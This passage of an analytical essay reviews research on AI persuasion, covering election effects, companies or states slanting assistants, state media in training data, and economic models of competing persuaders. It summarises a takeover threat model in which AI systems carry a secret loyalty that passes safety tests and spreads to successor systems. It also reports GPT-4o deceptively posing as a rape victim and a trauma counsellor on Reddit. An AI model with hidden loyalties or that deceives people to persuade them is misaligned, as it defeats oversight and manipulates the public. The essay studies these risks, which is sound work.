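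An open-weight model might now be able to do the scoring in place of OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the best ones have far more general ability than GPT-4o had in 2024. The conversations are harder to replace, because a developer needs a record of what both sides said and a measurement of whether anyone changed their mind. At an average of nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations would take about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour, roughly the rate in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £100,000 before any other expense. A political party, a state or a large fraud ring could afford that, but most people who download a model could not.

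The UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, treats such records as sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, both to protect participants' privacy and because conversations marked with their results could help someone train a persuasive model. The owner of a popular assistant already has plenty of conversations but would still have to find out which ones changed people's minds.

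A later study also found that training can make a small open model more persuasive, but the gain was modest. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive writing increased its effect by 0.3 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small, and a further stage of training added nothing. Texts from GPT-4, a far larger model, moved readers no more than a neutral text did. However, the participants read texts rather than conversing with a model, and the 2025 experiments found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

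Even the strongest hosted models were available for ordinary political persuasion, so someone who has a lawful message and can pay for access doesn't need an open model. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots argued for their assigned side in almost every conversation, and the researchers report a single refusal, by Claude.

### Few visible effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little AI persuasion in the American midterms of November 2026, though AI that persuades this well ought to be showing up in elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending and lost heavily, and polls in the key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One reported that 1.7 per cent of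 the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that the covert foreign operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had failed to find real audiences.

The election result is weak evidence. Most of the money was spent on advertisements, which aren't interactive, so the result is a poor guide to how persuasive conversation is. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction.

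The effect of a campaign depends much more on the reply rate than on the size of the model. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1,700 reply. Even if each of them moves by the full 13 points that AI achieved in the experiments, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for any poll to detect. AI can therefore be more persuasive than a champion debater in conversation and still have no visible effect on an election. Doubling the number of replies would double the campaign's effect, while using a model trained with ten times the computation would raise it by only about an eighth (1.6 points on top of 13).

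The difficulty of reaching people is therefore the most convincing explanation for the gap. The experimenters paid people to take part, which a texting campaign can't do. Payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking, since participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet stayed for seven on average. Many people seem happy to continue once they have started, but getting them to start is expensive, which is why AI has not made persuasion nearly free. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, against $100 by traditional methods.

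Some people's opinions are also harder to change than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli suspects that anyone willing to discuss an issue with a stranger doesn't hold a very firm view on it, and the first of the 2025 experiments deliberately used issues with moderate public support. A voter may change their mind about a transport policy far more readily than about their party. But chatbots can influence votes too. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the Cornell researcher David Rand describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which a chatbot tried to turn Harris supporters towards Trump and Trump supporters towards Harris. Conversations lasting about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement.

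Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, judges AI's persuasiveness differently from the experimenters. Linch rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and making an idea fashionable. That judgement rests mostly on how little AI persuasion seems to be happening, and Linch admits to being unsure, because researchers measure persuasion much less well than hacking or mathematics. Experiments also lag behind the models. The latest by Hackenburg and colleagues ended in May 2026, and developers have since released several stronger systems.

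Experiments may understate what an unscrupulous user could do, since ethics committees don't let researchers lie freely. Linch points to a covert study by researchers in Zurich, who had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some of its accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black opponent of Black Lives Matter. The accounts changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the lying helped. The Zurich study does show the model persuading unpaid people on a real website, though they had come to the forum willing to hear opposing views.

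Few campaigns have tried anything similar, so the effects may be missing partly because hardly anyone is using AI in the way that works best. Campaigns are starting to notice that voters already ask chatbots questions. Marketplace reports that a candidate for a transit board near Denver discovered that chatbots had no information about his race. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, so that chatbots could find them when voters asked.

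## What could a government or company do as the sole controller of persuasive AI?

A government or company that alone controlled persuasive AI could use it in its own campaigns, decide what other people may use it to argue for, or slant the everyday answers of an assistant that millions of people consult. Slanting answers would not require finding an audience first, as a campaign does, because people already use the assistant.

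### Keeping the best persuader for oneself

Suppose one party in an election has AI and its rival has professional canvassers. In the British experiments, AI moved people about six points further than canvassers did, but the difference in volume would probably matter more. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, so 100 canvassers could hold about 430 an hour, while the party with AI could talk to every willing voter at once. At the £140 an hour the experimenters paid, each canvasser's conversation would cost about £33. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main beneficiaries may be those who already have the most resources, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. Because AI was more persuasive than even the experts, these organisations could use it to assist their professional persuaders and, in text campaigns, to replace them.

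Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay from when GPT-3 was new, describes how such an advantage could grow. Political and religious movements would use AI to recruit members and to make existing members harder for rivals to convert. A larger movement would have more money and more data about people, so it could build better tools and grow further. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But Kokotajlo expected access to be unequal, which would leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

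Kokotajlo called the essay speculation and expected the change to be gradual, because defences would improve too. The essay's emphasis on data has held up well, since researchers in the 2025 experiments used tens of thousands of measured conversations to make models more persuasive. LSE quotes their warning that powerful groups with privileged access to such training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

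Some companies already have sole use of models better than anything the public can get. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous also becomes the only one that can use it.

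Outsiders don't know how persuasive these private models are. Much larger models were only a little more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, so a model that is far better at mathematics or hacking may be only slightly better at changing minds. It could still help a persuader in other ways, such as by planning a campaign or finding which arguments worked in thousands of earlier conversations. But at least two rival companies have such models, so neither is a sole controller.

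### Deciding what the model will argue for

Even if everyone has the same model, the company that supplies it still has power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier can decide which positions the model will argue for, and so give one side an advantage even when both sides use it.

Suppose a parliament is debating a tax on AI companies, and campaigners on both sides use the same AI assistant to talk to voters. If the assistant's owner made it refuse to argue for the tax, campaigners would notice. They would be less likely to notice if it argued for the tax slightly less well. If the owner reduced its persuasiveness on that side to the level of the elite debaters in the experiments, supporters of the tax would lose about 4.6 points in every conversation, but the assistant would still seem like an excellent persuader.

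AI companies' assistants already handle politics differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked about a topic such as abortion or Catalan independence. Claude refused to discuss the contested topics with most users. It engaged more often with conservatives, but didn't adopt their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. A company could create a pattern like these on purpose, and users who see only their own conversations couldn't detect it. The study doesn't show that either company intended its assistant's pattern.

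McKenna thinks the danger would remain even if the suppliers meant well. Nobody can think of every argument on every issue, so people get most of the arguments they know from others. A person needs time to construct and publish an argument, whereas an AI can produce a huge number within minutes. Only a few companies can afford to build the best systems. If those companies came to supply most of the arguments people encounter and were wrong about which ones were good, other people would struggle to correct them.

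The cost of building a model is less of a barrier now that anyone can rent or download one that is months behind the best models. But a downloaded copy keeps its developer's slant unless the user trains it further, which few people will do.

### Slanting everyday answers

People ask assistants about history, news and policy, and a slant in the answers could influence them even if nobody intended it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

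Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher (the default version), with a liberal slant, or with a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

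| Source of the summaries | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries moved readers by a tenth of a point on a scale four points long. This is fairly weak evidence of unintended influence, because the study covered only two events and couldn't detect the effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The evidence for deliberate influence is stronger. The liberal summaries moved readers in all three groups, although the conservative ones reliably moved only conservatives.

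A small effect can matter if the assistant reaches enough people. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters ask the same assistant about an issue, and its answers move them by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift across all voters is then 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points, compared with about 0.2 points for a texting campaign that few voters answer. The comparison assumes that the assistant's effect lasts until the vote, which Shu and colleagues did not test.

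Biased assistants have changed people's views in other settings too. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises two experiments with 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Participants wrote about social issues with a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the participants' own views moved towards it. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

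GeekWire describes two University of Washington experiments with 299 Republicans and Democrats. One asked for their opinions on obscure issues such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. According to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025), the biased chatbots often swayed people by reframing the topic. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that framing was enough to change people's decisions. Its 336 participants decided whether to alter American defence spending, and those who used a chatbot that framed the choice around particular values set different budgets from those who used a neutral one.

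Search engines raised the same worry before chatbots did. In one experiment from *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, researchers ranked search results to favour one answer to whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of participants who gave the favoured answer rose from 135 before the search to 159 afterwards. An assistant often gives a single answer, without the other pages that a search engine lists further down.

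An owner could also influence people through an assistant's tone. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical company that makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. This might make people less angry about policing but not about taxes, if earlier training had taught the assistant to treat anger about policing as abusive. The company might only have wanted to cheer up its users. Outsiders can see little of how companies choose such settings or how often they change them.

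### When Grok's answers changed

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how easily an owner can alter an assistant's politics. In 2025 Grok began bringing up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That July, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts on Musk's social network X. Shu and colleagues report that this followed a change to its instructions that permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

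Both changes had such strange results that users noticed quickly. They show that an owner can change everyone's answers at once, but they are poor evidence that it could do so in secret. A change like the one Shu and colleagues tested, which altered emphasis but kept the facts accurate, would be much harder to notice because no single answer would look outrageous.

### One slant in many models

A government can influence models that it neither owns nor regulates by putting large amounts of its own text on the web, where developers get most of their training text. To trace how this happens with Chinese state media, Waight and colleagues collected newspaper articles that the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted, along with articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training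 models.

The researchers found extensive overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

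To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on more of it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

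American commercial models show a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, but split about evenly when the questions weren't about China. Larger models were more slanted. When another AI judged the answers, it rated the Chinese one more favourable in 88 per cent of cases for Claude Opus and 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

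The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Models described governments with tight control of the media more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and outsiders don't know exactly what text OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on. But the experiment with Llama shows that state media can cause this kind of slant. The researchers also repeated three of their six studies on newer models and got similar results.

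Many other governments publish on a large scale. The dataset in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) contains 118 million articles from state media. Such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web text in Uyghur, which is spoken mostly in China.

This weakens the case for wide release, whose supporters expect many models to expose one another's slants. Companies that train on the same web text can independently end up with models that have the same slant. Bostrom worried about many copies of one design, but competing designs may share a slant too. Someone who asks Claude, ChatGPT and a downloaded Llama model about Xi Jinping in Chinese may get three answers that seem to confirm one another.

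In the audit of 7,500 conversations, assistants still behaved very differently from one another on contested topics such as abortion, so each company's later training evidently matters. Shared slants are probably most likely to survive on subjects and in languages that developers pay little attention to.

### Could persuasion keep a ruler in power?

A ruler who relied on persuasion alone would have to keep persuading people, because the effect of a conversation mostly fades within months. People would also still see prices, wages and wars for themselves. McKenna argues that humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which may limit how far any technology can persuade them. However, participants in the experiments could barely tell false claims from true ones.

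Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list persuasion among the abilities that would help a small group seize power, alongside weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and can't do much if enough of them refuse.

Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that limit. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass their safety tests and then build the same loyalty into the systems they helped design. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack, plan and spread propaganda. Davidson and colleagues think the risk would be serious even with several equally capable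 AI companies, though higher with only one. Their argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

Persuasion would probably matter most in the early stages of such a plan, while the leader still needed other people. Propaganda might win an election, persuade legislators to relax a limit on the leader's powers, or convince army officers to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Once machines did the work of soldiers and officials, the leader would have much less reason to persuade anyone. Strikes would also lose their force, because AI could replace the strikers.

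Until then, persuasion would work better alongside other kinds of control. Censorship would keep people from hearing the opposing case, and surveillance would identify people who weren't convinced, so that the police could arrest them. Persuasion alone might put someone in office, but it probably couldn't keep them there against opponents still free to speak, organise and vote.

Wide release would therefore address only part of the danger. It would give a ruler's opponents persuasive AI, but not soldiers, data centres or police files. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their capabilities with several independent groups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, within and across countries. A developer could provide this access through a hosted service, without letting anyone download the model.

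### Competition, the press and the law

One objection to these fears is that no government or company has sole control of persuasive AI today, and that competition, journalism and the law make such control hard to gain or abuse. The Grok episodes support this objection, because people publicised the strange answers and xAI had to explain one of the changes. Waight and colleagues mention that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Anyone who disliked either company's behaviour could switch to another assistant.

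Publicity about bias can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to give up a misconception about economic policy for the view most academic economists hold. Some first saw a warning that the chatbot was biased. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the party they opposed. People who thought the chatbot was biased against their side were harder to persuade.

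A newspaper that exposed a slanted assistant could therefore reduce its influence. But the chatbot in this experiment argued for the expert consensus, so the warning made it less effective at correcting people's misconceptions. A government could use similar accusations to discredit an honest assistant that contradicted it.

Publicity depends on somebody noticing the slant. An investigator looking for a small slant has to ask the same questions many times while posing as different kinds of user, and few people will do that for the assistant they use every day. News organisations could do it, but they are losing money. An article in Prospect argues that AI answers take readers away from news sites, which reduces the advertising income that pays for reporting. Its author's non-profit site, Global Voices, had to block traffic from whole countries after automated programs copied its articles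 so aggressively that they knocked it offline. State-owned media have not faced the same financial pressure, according to Waight and colleagues, and often leave their articles free for AI developers to copy.

Companies are easier to restrain by law than governments. A regulator can order a company to disclose a change to its AI or sell part of its business, but a government that controls the AI may also appoint the regulator. Competition helps less if all the competitors answer to the same government. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences, and a rival developer in China would have to follow the same government rules. Five suppliers in different countries might therefore expose one another's biases better than fifty in one country.

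## Do competing persuaders cancel each other out?

Supporters of wide release expect rival persuaders to check one another. Equally strong opposing messages could leave average opinion where it started, or rivals could expose each other's errors and leave the audience better informed than either side wanted. Economists have mostly studied the second possibility, and their standard example is a criminal trial.

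### A prosecutor with and without an opponent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a hypothetical judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when the evidence makes guilt at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

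The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants in 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation is useless to her.

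In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), the same two economists, Gentzkow and Kamenica, added a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty and is equally free to investigate. The prosecutor's imprecise investigation no longer works, because the defence can answer it with a test that proves the guilt of just one of the 60. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor could respond by clearing one innocent defendant, which would leave 29 guilty people among 58, and the judge would convict all 58. One lawyer or the other can always gain by revealing a little more, until nothing is left to reveal. In the model both lawyers choose at the same time, but this reasoning rules out any outcome in which the judge remains unsure, so she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

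More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica also prove that under the same assumptions, adding persuaders or making their aims more opposed tends to increase the information the audience gets.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, had been more cautious. They found that a decision-maker who understands the situation and the persuaders' motives may not need competition. For example, a car buyer who knows that the seller would show her a good service history can treat a missing one as bad news. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition between persuaders does not generally bring out all the relevant information, although it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed. This is a problem for supporters of release, since the people who most need protection often don't know who is trying to persuade them.

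### When competition reveals less

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) acknowledges that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. It depends partly on what evidence each persuader can produce and partly on whether there is anything they would all like to hide.

They use another trial to illustrate a common secret. The defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers want opposite verdicts, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn about the CIA's methods and train their members accordingly. If the lawyers worry about this only slightly, the judge still learns the truth. At one intermediate level of worry, she may end up only 75 per cent sure, whichever way she leans. If they worry enough, neither lawyer reveals anything, and she has to decide based on what she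 believed at the start.

Competition can also leave people less informed when persuaders have little evidence to choose from. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies rivals with exactly opposed interests, such as environmental and corporate lobbyists who commission separate reports on a climate bill. The politician nearly always learns the truth, but if the lobbyists can commission only a few kinds of report, competition sometimes leaves the politician knowing less. The paper also cites Kartik and colleagues (2017), in which experts must pay to gather evidence and may gather less of it when others are doing the same. AI makes arguments easy to produce, but it doesn't make it much easier to gather evidence by inspecting a factory or interviewing witnesses in a war zone.

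In other cases each persuader knows only part of the truth. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers two sellers who each know the quality of their own product but not the other's. Whether honesty is in both sellers' interest depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. The buyer can always make it in their interest by committing in advance to a rule for how she will respond to their evidence. A company could publish such a rule for its suppliers, but millions of voters can't agree on one.

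Adding sellers helps, though perhaps slowly. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, found that each seller reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but that they all reveal everything only as that number approaches infinity.

### How AI persuasion differs from a trial

The prosecutor and the defence lawyer choose what to investigate, but they can't invent the results. An AI persuader can make up evidence, and people in the British experiments hardly noticed false claims. If both lawyers could forge evidence, a sensible judge would ignore them both and learn nothing from either. True claims still have some advantage outside the courtroom. Anyone can look up the text of a bill, and the quiz takers who argued with Claude were easier to persuade of right answers than wrong ones.

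The judge also reasons perfectly. Real people respond to evidence, at least in some settings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. When it only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, their belief fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than when it was openly instructed to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. But the judge also allows for how the prosecutor selected the evidence, which is harder than responding to it and requires her to know what he wants.

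Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps to know a persuader's aims. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 1,500 people on a range of policy issues and found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent cut its effect by 6.8 points. Labelling it as AI without mentioning the intent made almost no difference. The subject may explain the conflicting results, since facts can rebut a false conspiracy theory but often can't settle a policy dispute. In any case, propagandists using false accounts won't disclose their intent or their use of AI.

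The least realistic assumption is that the audience hears both sides. Most voters ignore campaigns, and those who listen to one may never hear from its rival. Suppose two campaigns each reach a random fifth of the public and move the people they reach by 10 points in opposite directions. Then 4 per cent of the public hears both campaigns, 16 per cent hears only the first, and 16 per cent hears only the second. Average opinion doesn't change, so the campaigns would appear in a poll to have cancelled out, even though almost a third of the public has moved by 10 points. If each campaign contacts people who already lean its way, the two groups move further apart.

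Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the audience can take in any amount of information without effort, and they point out that this prevents a persuader from drowning out the others with useless messages. Online, one side can bury the other's replies under thousands of posts. An honest opponent may not have to match that volume, because the AI in *Just the Facts* used about half as many words when told to be concise and was not detectably less persuasive. However, that AI had each participant's full attention.

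Releasing AI models widely makes rival persuaders more equal in the quality of their models, but not in money or reach. In a city of 500,000 voters, one party might pay for 50,000 AI conversations and its opponent for 5,000 with the same model. If each conversation moves one voter by 13 points, the richer party shifts average opinion by 1.3 points and the poorer one by 0.13, cancelling only about a tenth of the richer party's effect. A voter's own AI might supply the arguments that the poorer party couldn't afford to deliver, but the voter would have to ask for them.

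### Rulers who take turns

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a political model that leaves out evidence and treats persuasion as a way to buy support. A ruling elite, meaning whoever governs and can shape public opinion, must choose between two policies and needs half the public to support the one it wants. The elite benefits from getting its way, but changing public opinion has a cost that rises faster and faster with the size of the change, because a few people are easier to win over than a whole society.

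If an elite gains a benefit of 1 from getting its way, and changing the minds of a share x of the public costs 25x², then an elite whose policy has 40 per cent support needs another 10 per cent. Persuading them costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is less than the benefit. At 30 per cent support the cost is 25 × 0.2² = 1, equal to the benefit, and below that the elite gives up. Likewise, an elite that opposes a policy can profitably overturn a majority of up to 70 per cent in favour of it. These limits apply when the elite has no future decisions to plan for, and they widen as the cost of persuasion falls.

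| Cost of persuasion | Support levels from which the elite can profitably get its way | Majority large enough to deter a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25x² | 30% to 70% | 70% |
| 10x² | 18% to 82% | 82% |
| 4x² | 0% to 100% | 100% |

An elite that does plan ahead has a reason to divide the public. For example, it might want a policy that has 60 per cent support, but have an even chance of wanting the opposite next year. If it does nothing now, switching later would mean lowering support to 50 per cent, which would cost 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, or 0.125 on average. If it lowers support to 55 per cent now, it pays 25 × 0.05² = 0.0625 now and an average of about 0.031 later, for a total of 0.094. It therefore saves money by turning some people against a policy that it currently favours. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will either leave opinion alone or push it towards an even split, and that it will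 push faster when persuasion is cheaper. This holds whether the elite is selfish or public-spirited, since both want to be able to change course.

Adding a second elite changes these incentives. In this version, the two elites have opposite aims and alternate in power, and only the one in power can persuade. Say that 65 per cent of the public supports the current ruler's policy and that shifting the opinion of a share x of the public costs 25x². If the ruler leaves opinion there, its successor can overturn the majority for 25 × 0.15² = 0.56 and gain 1. If the ruler first spends 0.06 to raise support to 70 per cent, its successor would have to pay 1 to gain 1 and has no reason to try. The policy then stays in place when the rival takes over, which benefits the first ruler if it still wants that policy. Rivalry can therefore leave the public more united than a single elite would.

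This protection depends on persuasion being expensive. When the cost falls to 10x², the ruler needs 82 per cent support to deter its rival, and at 4x² it needs unanimity. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, high costs leave wide ranges of opinion that neither elite tries to change. At low costs no majority is safe, so both elites push the public towards an even split, where each can enact its own policy when in power. The elites take turns setting policy rather than cancelling each other's influence, and public opinion hardly restrains either of them.

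If the model is right, making persuasion cheap for two rival elites could remove a check that its high cost used to provide. But in the model only the government can persuade, which is an important difference from wide release. An opposition party, a newspaper or a neighbour with a chatbot could argue back during the ruler's term, and this might make opinion harder to steer. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the last ruler left it, although the effects of AI conversations mostly fade within months.

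### Experiments with opposing messages

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when the same people read competing arguments. On a proposal to limit urban growth, for example, one strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and a strong argument against was that it would make housing more expensive. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely offset each other. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, even if the weak one appeared more often.

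These results are good evidence that persuaders can cancel out when the audience hears both. They also suggest that a propagandist can't win just by repeating a bad argument to people who have seen a good one. But Chong and Druckman's later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), found that when days or weeks separated the competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. In an election, the side that can afford to talk to voters in the final week therefore has an advantage over a rival with equally good arguments who ran out of money a month before.

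*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which 480 participants recruited in Japan talked with two AI agents. One agent encouraged them to do something, and the other could raise counter-arguments. Participants tended to conform when the second agent came to agree with the first.

The same researchers controlled both agents, so this isn't a test of rival campaigns. It does suggest that a propagandist could stage a debate between fake accounts and have the opponent concede. Cheap AI makes both parts easy to write. Readers would see two sides and might feel they had heard a fair contest. Opposing voices therefore don't prove that anyone with opposing interests is behind them.

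### Competition between assistants

AI companies compete for users as well as for influence, and competing for users may discipline them more than an exchange of arguments would. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a policymaker deciding whether to adopt a policy that has an even chance of being harmful. Two experts know whether it is harmful. Each has a small chance of being unbiased, and otherwise wants the policy adopted even if it is harmful.

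If each expert has a 10 per cent chance of being unbiased, a policymaker who consults one expert decides correctly 55 per cent of the time. Listening to both may raise this only to about 60 per cent, because 81 per cent of the time both are biased and both recommend the policy. But if the policymaker can see in advance how each expert will turn facts into advice, and then listens to only one, the decision is always correct. A biased expert would rather be chosen than leave the decision to a rival who might be unbiased, so each tries to offer slightly better advice than the other, until both offer the truth. If the experts know that they have the same bias, neither has to compete and the policymaker gains nothing.

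Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems. Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI tries to help the patient get better, but also tries to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. No single one is trustworthy, but together they may serve the doctor as well as an AI with exactly her goals, provided that some mix of the sponsored AIs' goals matches hers.

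More exactly, some weighted sum of the AIs' preferences, plus a constant, must approximately equal the user's own. In symbols, u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c, where u is the user's utility, U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of the AIs, and no weight w is negative. As an invented example, suppose a patient would gain 6 points from drug A and 8 from drug B, and each AI adds 4 points for its sponsor's drug.

| Option | Value to the doctor | Value to company A's AI | Value to company B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
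|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| No drug | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The condition holds if the doctor has to choose between the two drugs. For each drug, the average of the AIs' values is 2 points above her own, so the companies' biases cancel and drug B correctly ranks first. The condition fails if she can also prescribe nothing, which is best for this patient. Each AI ranks its own company's drug above no drug, the average ranks drug B first, and no other weighting reproduces the doctor's preferences. Competition can correct each company's bias toward its own product, but not the bias they share toward selling a drug.

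Collina and colleagues prove three results for users who meet this condition. In the first, the user knows how each AI will converse and consults all of them. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best decision, competition among the misaligned ones will too. The second result covers a less calculating user, who reports her views honestly and tends to pick better options without always picking the best. She does nearly as well, as long as a perfectly aligned AI could teach her roughly what each option is worth. In the third, the user tests all the AIs and then relies on the one that serves her best. This result needs the fewest assumptions about who knows what and is closest to how people choose a chatbot.

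They also tested whether the condition is plausible. In one experiment, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt served as the imperfect AIs. The best mixture of the AIs matched the stand-in's judgments much better than any single one did. The researchers found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls.

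The best mixture can never fit worse than its best member, since all the weight could go to that member, so only the size of the improvement counts as evidence. The reworded prompts were also all written for the same target and produced different errors, which is the most favourable case for averaging. Commercial models can err in the same direction, as they do when they describe China's government more favourably in Chinese. Ordinary users would also struggle to test assistants for a small slant before choosing one.

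Even if the condition holds, these theorems show only that people are protected from the assistants they consult. A foreign intelligence service that runs false accounts isn't competing for users, so it loses nothing when someone finds a better chatbot.

### Harms that add up

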